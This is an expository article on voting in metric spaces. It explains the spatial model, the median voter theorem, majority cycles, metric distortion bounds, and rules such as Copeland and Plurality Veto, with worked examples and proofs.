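# Voting in metric spaces: distances between voters and candidates, from rankings to text embeddings

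## Voters and candidates as points in one space

The spatial model of voting treats voters and candidates as points in one space. A voter's point marks her favorite outcome, and she likes a candidate less the farther away it is. Political scientists have used the model since the mid-twentieth century to explain how people vote and why parties take the positions they do. Since 2015, computer scientists have used a more general version to judge voting rules. They add up the distances from all voters to each candidate and measure how close the total for a rule's winner comes to the smallest total.

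### Five voters on a line

Suppose a town is electing a mayor and the only issue is how much to spend on buses each year. Five voters want to spend 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 million. Candidate A promises 1 million, B promises 5 and C promises 8. The distance between a voter and a candidate is the gap between the amount the voter wants to spend and the amount the candidate promises.

| Voter wants | Distance to A (1) | Distance to B (5) | Distance to C (8) | Her ranking |
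|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | A, B, C |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | B, A, C |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | C, B, A |
| 9 | 8 | 4 | 1 | C, B, A |
| **Social cost** | **18** | **14** | **19** | |

Each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest, so the last column follows from the three before it. The bottom row gives each candidate's total distance from the voters, called the *social cost*. Lower is better, and B has the lowest.

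If each voter named only a favourite, B would come last with one vote, while A and C would get two each. But B wins both of its head-to-head contests by three to two, because the voters at 4, 7 and 9 prefer B to A and the voters at 1, 2 and 4 prefer B to C. A candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head is a *Condorcet winner*, after the eighteenth-century French thinker who studied such contests.

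B wins both votes because B is the candidate nearest to the median voter, who is at 4 with two voters on either side of her. If a rival is to the right of B, the median voter is nearer to B than to the rival, so she is to the left of the halfway point between them, and so is everyone to her left. All of these voters prefer B, and together they make a majority. The same argument with left and right swapped shows that B also beats any rival to the left. So on a line, with an odd number of voters and no ties, the candidate nearest the median voter beats every other candidate in a majority vote. This is the median voter theorem, which the Scottish economist Duncan Black published in 1948.

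Black proved it with a weaker assumption than distances. Aldrich (2023) explains in *Duncan Black* that he assumed preferences are *single-peaked*: each voter has one favourite position, her *ideal point*, and likes alternatives less and less as they move away from it in either direction. She may mind overspending more than underspending by the same amount. Single-peakedness still restricts preferences. Osborne (1995) points out in *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule* that with three candidates on a line, no such voter can rank the middle one last. Accordingly, nobody in the town ranks B last.

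B is both the Condorcet winner and the candidate with the smallest total distance to the voters, but these can be different candidates. Majority voting ignores how strongly voters prefer a candidate, so three voters who are slightly closer to one candidate outvote two who are much closer to another.

### Metrics, rankings and rules

The same bookkeeping works in any space with a sensible notion of distance. A *metric* is a function $d$ that gives every pair of points a distance, under three conditions:

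- Distances are never negative: $d(x,y) \ge 0$.
- Distance is symmetric: $d(x,y) = d(y,x)$.
- The *triangle inequality* holds: $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$. No detour is shorter than the direct way.

*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) uses this model, with finite sets of voters and candidates. Two different points can be at distance zero, as the voter at 1 and candidate A are. The paper defines social cost as the average distance, while the bus example used the sum. With a fixed number of voters, both give the same comparisons between candidates.

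The model gets most of its power from the triangle inequality, which implies that a voter's costs for two candidates differ by at most the distance between the candidates: $|d(v,a) - d(v,b)| \le d(a,b)$. A and B are 4 apart, so no voter in the town finds one of them more than 4 worse than the other. The triangle inequality also implies that $d(a,b) \le d(v,a) + d(v,b)$. If even one voter is close to both candidates, the candidates must be close to each other, so no other voter's costs for them can differ by much.

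Most elections record voters' rankings but not their distances to the candidates. The list of all the rankings is the *ranking profile*. A metric is *consistent* with a profile if each voter is at least as close to X as to Y whenever she ranks X above Y. Many metrics can be consistent with the same profile. For example, if the voter at 9 wanted to spend 30 instead, her distances to A, B and C would grow to 29, 25 and 22, but her ranking would stay the same.

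A *ranking-based rule* (called "ordinal" in the literature) picks a winner from the ranking profile alone. A *distance-based rule* uses true or estimated distances and picks the candidate with the least social cost under them. With true distances, a distance-based rule always minimizes social cost, but a ranking-based rule may not. The *distortion* of a ranking-based rule is the worst-case ratio of its winner's social cost to the least possible, over all profiles and all metrics consistent with them.

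### More than one issue

The median voter theorem does not hold when voters disagree about two things at once. In one example, three voters are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, and candidates X, Y and Z, in clockwise order, are each 20 degrees clockwise from a different voter. The voter beside X ranks them X, Z, Y; the voter beside Y ranks them Y, X, Z; and the voter beside Z ranks them Z, Y, X. X beats Z by two votes to one, Z beats Y, and Y beats X, so there is no Condorcet winner. The three are equally good by social cost, since each candidate's distances to the voters are about 0.35, 1.53 and 1.88.

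*How Many Freemasons Are There?* (Suzuki and Vetta, 2020) credits Davis, Hinich and Ordeshook with observing that an electorate in two dimensions can lack a Condorcet winner. When candidates may take any position, there is usually no Condorcet winner. Osborne notes that a position is safe from every challenger only if each line through it splits the voters' ideal points in half, which happens only exceptionally. Requiring more than a bare majority for change can preserve some stability. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which the mean voter's favourite outcome is unbeatable when a challenger needs 64% of the vote.

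### What a candidate can be

Candidates can be people, objects, or policies. Cai and colleagues mention hiring decisions, conference papers, prizes, and friends choosing a restaurant. In the theory of committees, voters choose among policies, each a point in space (Enelow and Hinich, 1990).

Even when voters and candidates have numerical coordinates, as with city budgets, it remains open which distance to use, or whether to use one at all. Suppose a resident wants to divide 100 units as 50 for parks, 30 for roads and 20 for libraries. Proposal P offers 40, 40 and 20, and proposal Q offers 50, 38 and 12. One common metric adds up the differences, which puts P at distance 20 and Q at 16. Another takes the largest single difference, which gives 10 and 8. Q is nearer under both. But *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) also describes a view that uses no metric, in which people judge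 a budget by the issue that gets the smallest fraction of what they wanted for it. On this view the resident prefers P, because it gives parks four fifths of her ideal amount, while Q gives libraries only three fifths.

A candidate can also be a sentence, such as a proposal in a public consultation, and sentences have no obvious coordinates.

### Where the model comes from

The idea began with a model of shops in Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929). Buyers are spread evenly along a street with two sellers on it, and they pay to carry their purchases home. Hotelling wrote that distance was "only a figurative term for a great congeries of qualities", so the line could also measure the sourness of cider. He found that the sellers move close together, and he saw the same tendency in the similarity of Republican and Democratic platforms. He called the buyers' total transport cost a social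 cost and showed that it is lowest when the shops stand at the quarter points of the street, but competition does not keep them there. The quantity in the bottom row of the bus table derives from this total.

Black's theorem followed in 1948. Anthony Downs, an American economist, built a theory of party competition on the line in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), and later authors extended the model to many issues. Enelow and Hinich's *The Spatial Theory of Voting* (1984) is a standard introduction. In Hotelling's and Downs's models, candidates choose their positions in order to win. In the work on distortion, their positions are fixed, and the question is which candidate should win.

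### What the model takes for granted

Social cost rests on three assumptions, and each can fail separately.

In this model, how well a candidate suits a voter depends only on the distance between them. A candidate's honesty, or a voter's loyalty to a party, counts only if one adds it to the space as another dimension. The model also has trouble with voters who care about different issues to different degrees, a weakness that Merrill and Grofman stress in *A Unified Theory of Voting* (1999).

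Everyone's distances are on one scale, so a unit of distance counts the same for every voter. If the voters at 1 and 2 in the bus example cared twice as much as the others, their rows would double. A's total would become 19 and B's 21, so A would now have the smallest total, though no ballot had changed. The metric model excludes this particular case because the voter at 1 stands where A stands, so she cannot be 8 away from B when A is only 4 away. Real people may not respect that limit. Other work puts voters on one scale differently. In what *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) calls normalised social choice, each voter's values for all the candidates sum to 1 but can otherwise be almost anything.

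A candidate's social cost is the sum of its distances to all voters. With four voters at 0 and one at 10, a candidate at 0 has a social cost of 10 and a candidate at 5 has a social cost of 25. But no voter is more than 5 away from the second candidate, so someone who cares most about the worst-off voter would choose that one.

Cai and colleagues defend the metric assumption by arguing that a ranking-based rule with low distortion does well in every metric consistent with the ballots, so nobody has to believe in a particular one. This seems right, but the argument applies only to ranking-based rules, and it still requires that some metric fit. A distance-based rule uses specific distances and may choose badly if they are wrong.

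### Voting for a side

The best-known alternative to distance-based models, proposed in Rabinowitz and Macdonald's *A Directional Theory of Issue Voting* (1989), keeps the space but does not use distance to explain voters' preferences. It assumes that most people have only a diffuse sense of which direction they want policy to go, and feel more or less strongly about it. They favour candidates on their side of a neutral point and, within limits, prefer those further out on that side.

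Lewis and King (1999), in *No Evidence on Directional vs. Proximity Voting*, write the directional and proximity models as formulas. Let $v$ be the voter's position and $c$ the candidate's, both measured from the neutral point. Leaving out constants, the voter's utility is $vc$ in the directional model and $-(v-c)^2$ in the proximity model, which expands to $-v^2 - c^2 + 2vc$. The term $-v^2$ is the same for all candidates, so it doesn't affect a voter's ranking. The models can rank candidates differently only because of $-c^2$, which penalizes candidates far from the neutral point. When all candidates are equally far from it, the models rank them identically.

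In the town example, the Condorcet winner is B under the proximity model but A under the directional model, if the neutral point is 5, the amount the town spends now. The voter at 4 wants to spend slightly less than that. She is nearest to B, who promises no change, but A is the candidate on her side of the neutral point. Under the directional model she votes for A, as do the voters at 1 and 2, so A beats each rival by three to two.

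Rabinowitz and Macdonald found that American survey data supported their directional theory more strongly than the traditional proximity theory. Lewis and King doubted that such data could settle the question. Using a 1989 Norwegian election survey, they fitted a general formula that contains both models as special cases. They found a penalty on extreme parties on most issues, which counts against the directional model, but the $v^2$ term was close to zero, which counts against the proximity model. Each side's conclusion had depended on statistical assumptions that the data could not test. Merrill and Grofman combine the two models by assuming that voters expect a winner to deliver only a fraction of the promised change. In their example, a mildly conservative voter facing a conservative status quo backs the distant liberal if he expects less than two thirds of the promised change.

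### Positions from text

For most of this history, researchers got positions from survey scales or from votes. Neither helps much when the candidates are several hundred statements written by the participants in an online consultation, and nobody will rank them all. But a participant's own statement already tells us something about her views. An *encoder*, a trained model that turns a text into a list of numbers (its *embedding*), can place her statement and everyone else's in one space. We can then compute her distance to every candidate without asking her anything more, and a distance-based rule can use those distances.

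Such positions may carry information about preference. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) compared participants' own statements with the statements they had voted on, and found that people approved more often of statements closer to their own. The paper also suggests that this may be because people who share a view also share a vocabulary, and the encoder may be responding to the vocabulary.

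## What distances add to a ranking

Assuming that voters and candidates are points in a metric space does not limit how voters may rank the candidates. The distances define a best candidate, which makes it possible to score voting rules.

### Every ranking profile fits some metric

Every ranking profile has a consistent metric. For a profile with $m$ candidates, let each voter's distance to her $k$-th choice be $1 + k/m$, and let every other distance between two different points be 1. All these distances are between 1 and 2, so any two of them add up to at least 2, and no detour through a third point is shorter than the direct distance. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl (2015) make the same point in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*, the paper that began the study of distortion with distances.

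Ordinary Euclidean space is nearly as permissive. Bogomolnaia and Laslier showed in 2007 that any profile of $n$ voters and $m$ candidates fits into a Euclidean space whose dimension is the smaller of $n$ and $m-1$. Three candidates therefore always fit in a plane, however many people vote. Zeitlin and Coupette (2025), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, describe the construction for $n$ dimensions. Each voter gets an axis of her own and stands on it at distance $c$ from the origin. A candidate's coordinate on that axis is minus the rank the voter gives it. If $r_i(j)$ is the rank that voter $i$ gives candidate $j$, the squared distance between them is

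$$\|v_i - a_j\|^2 = c^2 + 2c\,r_i(j) + \|a_j\|^2.$$

Each step down the voter's ranking adds $2c$ to the squared distance, while the last term does not depend on $c$, so if $c$ is large enough, the distances follow the ranking. In one of the paper's examples, two voters rank five candidates in the orders 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 4, 5, 1, 3. With $c = 10$, the squared distances from first choice to last are 137, 145, 194, 200 and 234 for the first voter and 125, 160, 194, 197 and 234 for the second, increasing in both cases.

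Zeitlin and Coupette (2026) extend the dimension bound to all $p$-norms, which include Euclidean distance, the sum of the differences, and the largest single difference. For other norms, they prove the bound only for two voters (or two types of voter) in the plane and conjecture the rest.

Any set of ballots is consistent with some metric, but ballots can show that an electorate is not spread along one line, because on a line nobody ranks the middle of three candidates last.

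### Majority cycles in the plane

Every preference profile fits some metric space, including profiles with majority cycles. For example, a majority cycle arises when three voters are at the corners A, B and C of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 and three candidates are on its sides. Candidate P is one third of the way from A to B, Q is one third of the way from B to C, and R is one third of the way from C to A.

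| Voter | Distance to P | Distance to Q | Distance to R | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.67 | P, R, Q |
| B | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.88 | Q, P, R |
| C | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.33 | R, Q, P |
| **Social cost** | **1.88** | **1.88** | **1.88** | |

Voters A and B prefer P to R, A and C prefer R to Q, and B and C prefer Q to P. Whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters would prefer another candidate, but switching to either of the others leaves the voters' total distance to the winner unchanged.

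The cycle is harmless with only three candidates, but much less so when any point may be proposed. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that in more than one dimension, a single majority cycle can generally be expected to cover almost the whole space, so a chain of majority votes leads from almost any point to almost any other. The proof assumes only that voters' preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally.

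In the triangle, such a chain can start with a proposal at the centre, 0.58 from each voter. Its mirror image in the line through A and B is exactly as far from A and from B as the original, so a point slightly closer to the line is better for both of them and wins two to one. Reflecting this new proposal in the line through B and C, and the result in the line through C and A, with the same small shift towards the line each time, gives the next two proposals.

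| Proposal | Backed by | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| After one vote | A, B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 2.31 |
| After two votes | B, C | 1.53 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 3.26 |
| After three votes | C, A | 1.53 | 2.08 | 1.15 | 4.76 |

A majority supported each step, yet every voter ends up between two and four times as far from the proposal as she was at the start. More rounds can move the proposal arbitrarily far away. McKelvey concludes that a person who controls the order of votes can generally reach virtually any outcome, including one that everybody likes less than some alternative.

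In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller argue that the danger is smaller than this suggests. They find that votes move an outcome towards the centre much more easily than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end in the central area. The chain above depends on well-chosen proposals and on voters who never look more than one vote ahead.

The centre is the best point in the plane by social cost, because it has the smallest total distance to the voters. Each of the three votes increases that total. Any finite list of candidates includes at least one with the smallest total.

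### Defining distortion

The rankings are not enough to determine which candidate that is. The three rankings in the triangle also fit a metric from *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala, 2016), relabelled here to match the triangle. Voter A is at distance 1 from all three candidates. Voter B is at Q and 2 away from P and R. Voter C is 1 away from Q and R, and 3 away from P. The social costs are 6 for P, 2 for Q and 4 for R. Electing P therefore gives the lowest social cost if the voters are at the corners of the triangle, but three times the lowest if this second metric is the true one.

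Rankings rule out very little in general. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl show that any candidate X can be the best one, unless some rival is above X on every ballot. Suppose each voter is at distance 1 from X and from every candidate she ranks above X, and at distance 2 from the candidates she ranks below X. The average distance from the voters to X is then 1, and the average distance to any rival is larger because at least one voter ranks that rival below X.

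So a ranking-based rule cannot always find the best candidate, and the useful question is how far it can miss. Write $f$ for the rule, $\sigma$ for a ranking profile, and $SC(c,d) = \sum_v d(v,c)$ for the social cost of candidate $c$ under metric $d$. In symbols, the distortion of $f$ is

$$\operatorname{distortion}(f) = \sup_{\sigma}\ \sup_{d\ \text{consistent with}\ \sigma}\ \frac{SC(f(\sigma),d)}{\min_{c} SC(c,d)}.$$

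The symbol $\sup$ means the least upper bound, which is the maximum when there is one. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always picks a best candidate. If the rule returns a lottery, the numerator is the expected social cost of the candidate drawn. The rule chooses its winner or lottery using only $\sigma$, and the worst metric consistent with $\sigma$ is chosen afterwards.

For a single profile, a computer can find the worst ratio exactly. Given a winner W and a rival X, it treats the distances as unknowns, scales them so that X's cost is 1, and maximises W's cost. Consistency and the triangle inequality are both linear constraints, so this is a linear program. The largest result over all rivals is the worst ratio for W. Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala point out that this method can find the safest candidate for any given profile in polynomial time. In the three-voter cycle, the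 worst ratio is 3 for every candidate.

### Two voters and the bounds of 3 and 2

An election with only two voters and two candidates can force a ratio of 3. Voter 1 prefers W to X, and voter 2 prefers X to W. The ballots are symmetric, but a deterministic rule must elect one of the candidates. Suppose it elects W, and let the candidates be 2 apart on a line, with voter 1 midway between them and voter 2 at X. Voter 1 is at distance 1 from both candidates, so either ranking is consistent with her position. The total distance from the voters to W is $1 + 2 = 3$, and to X it is $1 + 0 = 1$. If the rule elects X instead, the mirror image of this arrangement gives the same ratio. So no deterministic ranking-based rule has distortion below 3.

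Voter 1's tie is not essential. In the proof by Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, half of $n$ voters are at X and the other half are slightly nearer to W than to X. The ratio approaches 3 as the difference between those two distances shrinks.

With two candidates, majority rule has distortion at most 3. Let the candidates W and X be $\ell$ apart, and let W have at least half of the $n$ votes. By the triangle inequality, a voter's distances to W and X add up to at least $\ell$. A voter who prefers W is at least as far from X as from W, so she is at least $\ell/2$ from X. The voters' total distance to X is therefore at least $n\ell/4$. Only voters who prefer X can be farther from W than from X. There are at most $n/2$ of them, and each is farther by at most $\ell$. The total distance to W therefore exceeds the total distance to X by at most $n\ell/2$, which is at most twice the total distance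 to X, so W's total is at most three times X's. The proof for any number of candidates is much harder, but *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah, 2020) proves that a rule with distortion 3 exists there too.

A lottery does better on the two-voter profile. Suppose it elects W with probability $p$. If voter 2 is at X and voter 1 is midway, the expected ratio is $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$. In the mirror image it is $1 + 2(1-p)$. The larger of the two is smallest at $p = 1/2$, where both equal 2, so no randomised rule has distortion below 2. Cai and colleagues report a higher lower bound of 2.11264 from larger elections. In either placement, the coin toss still has a one-half chance of electing the candidate whose total distance from the voters is three times the other's.

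These bounds depend on voters who barely care which candidate wins. *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich and Postl, 2015) limits this indifference with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, where every voter's distance to her favourite is at most $\alpha$ times her distance to her second choice. In its version of the two-candidate example, the ratio is $1 + 2\alpha$ for a deterministic choice and $1 + \alpha$ for the coin toss. With $\alpha = 1$ these are the 3 and 2 above. With $\alpha = 0$, each voter stands where her favourite does, both ratios fall to 1, and a tied vote means that the two candidates are equally good.

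### The same question with utilities

The computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006, before it was used with distances, for voters who get some non-negative utility from each candidate. The best candidate is the one with the largest total utility, and the ratio divides that total by the winner's.

Without further assumptions, the ratio has no upper limit for deterministic rules. Suppose one voter prefers W, the other prefers X, and the rule elects W. The first voter may value W at 1 and X at 0, while the second values W at 0 and X at a million. The ballots don't rule this out. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) adds that, when there are many voters, the best lottery ignores the ballots and draws a candidate at random.

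The usual remedy is to assume that each voter's utilities sum to 1. In their survey, Anshelevich and colleagues sketch the resulting bound for plurality, the rule that elects the candidate with the most first places. With $m$ candidates and $n$ voters, the winner has at least $n/m$ first places. Each of those voters values her favourite at $1/m$ or more, so the winner's total is at least $n/m^2$. No candidate's total can exceed $n$, so the ratio of the best total to the winner's is at most $m^2$. No deterministic rule improves on this by more than a constant factor.

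| Assumption | Best deterministic rule | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities without limits | unbounded | order $m$ |
| Utilities that sum to 1 | order $m^2$ | order $\sqrt{m}$ |
| Distances | 3 | just over 2.1 |

Under the sum-to-1 assumption, plurality is, oddly, as good as a deterministic rule can be, even though it ignores everything below first place. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) contrasts it with two rules that most theorists prefer but that have unbounded distortion: Copeland, which elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins, and Borda, which gives points for every place on the ballot. Suppose three voters rank four candidates in the orders KMLN, LMNK and NMKL. M beats each rival by two to one, so it wins under Copeland, and it also wins under Borda. But each voter may value her favourite at 1 and the others at 0, in which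 case M's total value is zero.

The same picture can be turned into distances by placing each voter at her favourite and 1 away from every other candidate. M then has a total cost of 3 and each rival 2, a ratio of only 1.5. A candidate with no supporters has zero utility but an ordinary cost, so part of the gap between the rows of the table comes from counting losses instead of gains, and the ratios are not directly comparable. Counting losses alone would still leave the ratio unbounded, because the voter who prefers W could have costs near zero for both candidates while the other voter has a huge cost for W alone. The triangle inequality rules out such costs.

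### Objectives other than the total

The total distance can be small even when a minority of voters are very far from the winner, as in the earlier example with four voters at 0 and one at 10. We might therefore expect a rule with low distortion to treat the worst-off voters badly.

Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala measure a candidate by the sum of the $k$ largest voter costs. With $k = 1$ this is the cost of the worst-off voter, and with $k = n$ it is the social cost. For each $k$ they divide the winner's sum by the smallest sum of any candidate, and the largest of these ratios is the *fairness ratio*. In the example it is 2 for the candidate at 0, whose worst-off voter is 10 away, against 5 for the other candidate. If a deterministic rule has a fairness ratio of at most $\alpha$, its winner is also within a factor $\alpha$ of the best under every $p$-norm of the voters' costs, from the plain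 sum to the maximum.

Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules*, proved that a rule with distortion $D$ has a fairness ratio of at most $D + 2$. The case of the worst-off voter takes a few lines. Let $f$ be the largest distance from any voter to the winner W, and let $u$ be the voter at that distance. Let Y be the candidate whose worst-off voter fares best, and let $g$ be that voter's distance to Y. For any voter $v$, the way from $u$ to W through Y and $v$ is no shorter than the direct way:

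$$f \le d(u,Y) + d(Y,v) + d(v,W) \le 2g + d(v,W).$$

So every voter is at least $f - 2g$ from W. W's average distance from the voters is therefore at least $f - 2g$, and Y's is at most $g$. Distortion $D$ means the first average is at most $D$ times the second, so $f - 2g \le Dg$, which gives $f/g \le D + 2$. For larger $k$, the proof averages over the $k$ worst-off voters.

Some elections come close to this difference of 2. Suppose candidates W and X are at 0 and 2 on a line, one voter is at 3, and all the others are at 1 and vote for W. As the number of voters grows, the ratio of W's total distance to X's approaches 1, but the voter at 3 is three times as far from W as any voter is from X.

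The result does not cover every objective. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl also judge candidates by their median distance from the voters, and by that measure no deterministic rule has a worst-case ratio below 5. At lower percentiles, such as the 25th, no deterministic rule has a bounded ratio.

### A worst case over unknown metrics

A rule designed for the worst case is useful even if no real electorate looks like the two-voter example, with half the people at one candidate and the other half undecided. As Cai and colleagues point out in discussing the metric assumption, the guarantee holds in every consistent metric at once, so it limits the damage whatever the true distances are. Every profile has a consistent metric, so no one can show from the ballots alone that the limit does not apply.

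The reply does not show which of two rules does better in ordinary elections. In the bus example, the two candidates tied for the most first places have total distances of 18 and 19, about a third more than the best candidate's 14. A rule's worst case does not show how often such mild losses occur, so a rule with distortion 3 may well lose more on average than one with distortion 5.

Knowing that the voters disagree about only one issue doesn't help a deterministic rule either, because the two-voter example lies on a line, so the bound of 3 still holds. It helps lotteries a little, since Anshelevich and Postl give one with distortion 2 on the line, which no lottery can reach in general metric spaces.

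## Deterministic rules and the bound of 3

The two-voter example showed that no deterministic ranking-based rule has distortion below 3. Most familiar rules have distortion far above 3, and for some it grows without bound as the number of candidates increases. The table lists the main rules for an election with $m$ candidates, from worst to best.

| Rule | How it picks the winner | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
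| Plurality | Most first places | $2m-1$ |
| Borda | Most points, from $m-1$ for a first place down to 0 for a last | $2m-1$ |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts head-to-head results from the most lopsided to the closest, skips any that would complete a cycle, and elects the candidate left on top | order $\sqrt{m}$ |
| Single transferable vote | Drops the candidate with the fewest first places, passes those ballots to their next choice, and repeats | at most order $\log m$ |
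| Copeland | Most head-to-head wins | 5 |
| Weighted uncovered set | Fewest heavy head-to-head defeats | about 4.236 |
| Plurality Matching | Any candidate that passes a test based on pairing voters | 3 |
| Plurality Veto | Voters take turns removing points from candidates | 3 |

### Support against the best candidate

With two candidates, majority rule keeps the winner within a factor of 3. The argument never needed exactly half the voters, and other candidates make no difference to it. If a share $p$ of the $n$ voters prefers W to X, and W and X are $\ell$ apart, the same steps show that X's social cost is at least $pn\ell/2$ and that W's exceeds it by at most $(1-p)n\ell$. So

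$$\frac{SC(W)}{SC(X)} \le 1 + \frac{2(1-p)}{p} = \frac{2}{p} - 1.$$

With $p = 1/2$ this bound is 3. So if a candidate beats the best candidate head-to-head, its total distance to the voters is at most three times the best candidate's. The same limit always holds for a Condorcet winner.

Plurality and Borda do badly because they can elect someone whom very few voters prefer to the best candidate. A plurality winner has at least $n/m$ first places, which guarantees only $p \ge 1/m$, so the formula gives a bound of $2m-1$. The winner W reaches this bound when all candidates tie on first places, W wins the tie, W's $n/m$ supporters are midway between W and the best candidate X, and all other voters and candidates are at X. With ten candidates, W's cost is then 19 times X's.

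Borda has the same limit, for a different reason. A voter who prefers W to X can give W up to $m-1$ points more than X, while a voter who prefers X may give X only one point more than W. A few voters who rank W far above X can therefore outweigh many who rank X just above W. Suppose there are five candidates and nine voters. Seven voters rank X first and W second, and the other two rank W first and X last, so W beats X by 29 points to 28. If X and W are 2 apart, the seven voters are at X, the two are midway between X and W, and the other three candidates are at W, then W's total distance is 16 and X's is 2.

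Single transferable vote does better, with distortion that grows only logarithmically. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* credits this result to Skowron and Elkind. For a while, ranked pairs seemed the existing rule most likely to achieve a distortion of 3. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl had proved that it does so with up to four candidates, and they conjectured the same for any number. Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala refuted this, and David Kempe later showed that the distortion of ranked pairs grows with the square root of the number of candidates.

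### Copeland's rule and majorities in two steps

A Copeland winner W may lose to the best candidate X, but then W beats some third candidate Y who beats X. Otherwise X would beat W and everyone W beats, so X would have more wins. The *uncovered set* consists of the candidates who, for every rival, beat either that rival or someone who beats that rival.

Applying the bound of 3 twice would give 9, but Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl proved that the true figure is 5.

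- At least half the voters prefer Y to X, and each of them is at least $y/2$ from X.
- At least half prefer W to Y. For such a voter $v$, $d(v,X) + y \ge d(v,Y) \ge d(v,W) \ge \ell - d(v,X)$, so she is at least $(\ell-y)/2$ from X.
- A voter in both groups prefers W to X, so she is at least $\ell/2$ from X, which is the sum of the two amounts.

Adding over all voters, X's social cost is at least $\frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{y}{2} + \frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{\ell-y}{2} = n\ell/4$. (If $y$ is larger than $\ell$, the voters who prefer Y to X are enough to give this bound.) A direct majority for W over X gives the same lower bound, but it also means that at most half the voters are farther from W than from X. With two steps, every voter may be farther from W. W's cost can then exceed X's by $n\ell$, which is four times the lower bound on X's cost, so the ratio can reach 5.

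Two voters are enough for Copeland to reach a ratio of 5. Suppose W is at 0, X at 2 and Y at 4 on a line, with one voter at 2 and the other at 3. The voter at 2 ranks X, W, Y, and the voter at 3 ranks Y, X, W. X beats W by two votes to none, W ties with Y, and Y ties with X. If W wins its tie with Y, and Y wins its tie with X, each candidate has one win. Copeland may then elect W, whose total distance from the voters is 5, although X's is only 1.

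In *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules*, Munagala and Wang (2019) gave the first deterministic rule with a proven distortion below 5. The rule also uses the sizes of the head-to-head majorities. A candidate W qualifies if, for each rival X, either at least 38.2% of voters prefer W to X, or there is a Y such that at least 38.2% prefer W to Y and at least 61.8% prefer Y to X. The 61.8% threshold is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and it makes the worst-case bounds for the two conditions equal. For the direct condition, the formula above gives $2/0.382 - 1$, which is about 4.236, or exactly $2+\sqrt5$ without rounding.

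Such a candidate always exists. Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* that it is easy to find one by counting, for each candidate, the rivals whom more than 61.8% of voters prefer to it, and electing the candidate with the lowest count. This is Copeland's rule with a higher threshold for a defeat.

### Plurality Veto

In *PLURALITYVETO*, Kizilkaya and Kempe (2022) proposed a rule simple enough to run on paper. Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. The voters then act one at a time, in any fixed order, each taking one point from her least favorite candidate among those that still have points. There are $n$ points and $n$ voters, so the last voter takes the last point, and the candidate that held it wins.

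Suppose a fourth candidate, D, enters the race in the bus town and promises 9.5 million. The voters at 1 and 2 rank the candidates A, B, C, D. The voter at 4 ranks them B, A, C, D, the voter at 7 C, B, D, A, and the voter at 9 D, C, B, A. D takes a first-place vote from C, so plurality now elects A. Under Plurality Veto, the voters act from left to right as follows.

| Voter | Takes a point from | Whose first choice that was | Points left for A, B, C, D |
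|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | D | 9 | 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | C | 7 | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 7 | A | 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 9 | B | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

B wins with a single first place. It still has the smallest social cost, 14, since D's is 24.5.

The third column contains the proof that the rule has distortion 3. Every point comes from one voter's first choice, and every voter removes one point. So the vetoes pair each voter $v$ with a voter $u$ whose first choice $v$ vetoed, and every voter appears exactly once as $v$ and once as $u$. (A voter may be paired with herself.) Let $w$ be the winner, $o$ the best candidate, and $t$ the first choice of $u$. When $v$ vetoed $t$, the winner $w$ still had points, and $v$ chose the candidate she liked least, so $w$ is no farther from her than $t$. The triangle inequality, applied along the way from $v$ to $o$ to $u$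 to $t$, gives

$$d(v,w) \le d(v,t) \le d(v,o) + d(o,u) + d(u,t) \le d(v,o) + 2\,d(u,o).$$

The last step holds because $t$ is $u$'s favourite, so $t$ is no farther from $u$ than $o$ is. When we sum over all voters $v$, the terms $d(v,o)$ add up to the social cost of $o$. The terms $d(u,o)$ do too, because each voter plays the role of $u$ once. The social cost of $w$ is therefore at most three times that of $o$.

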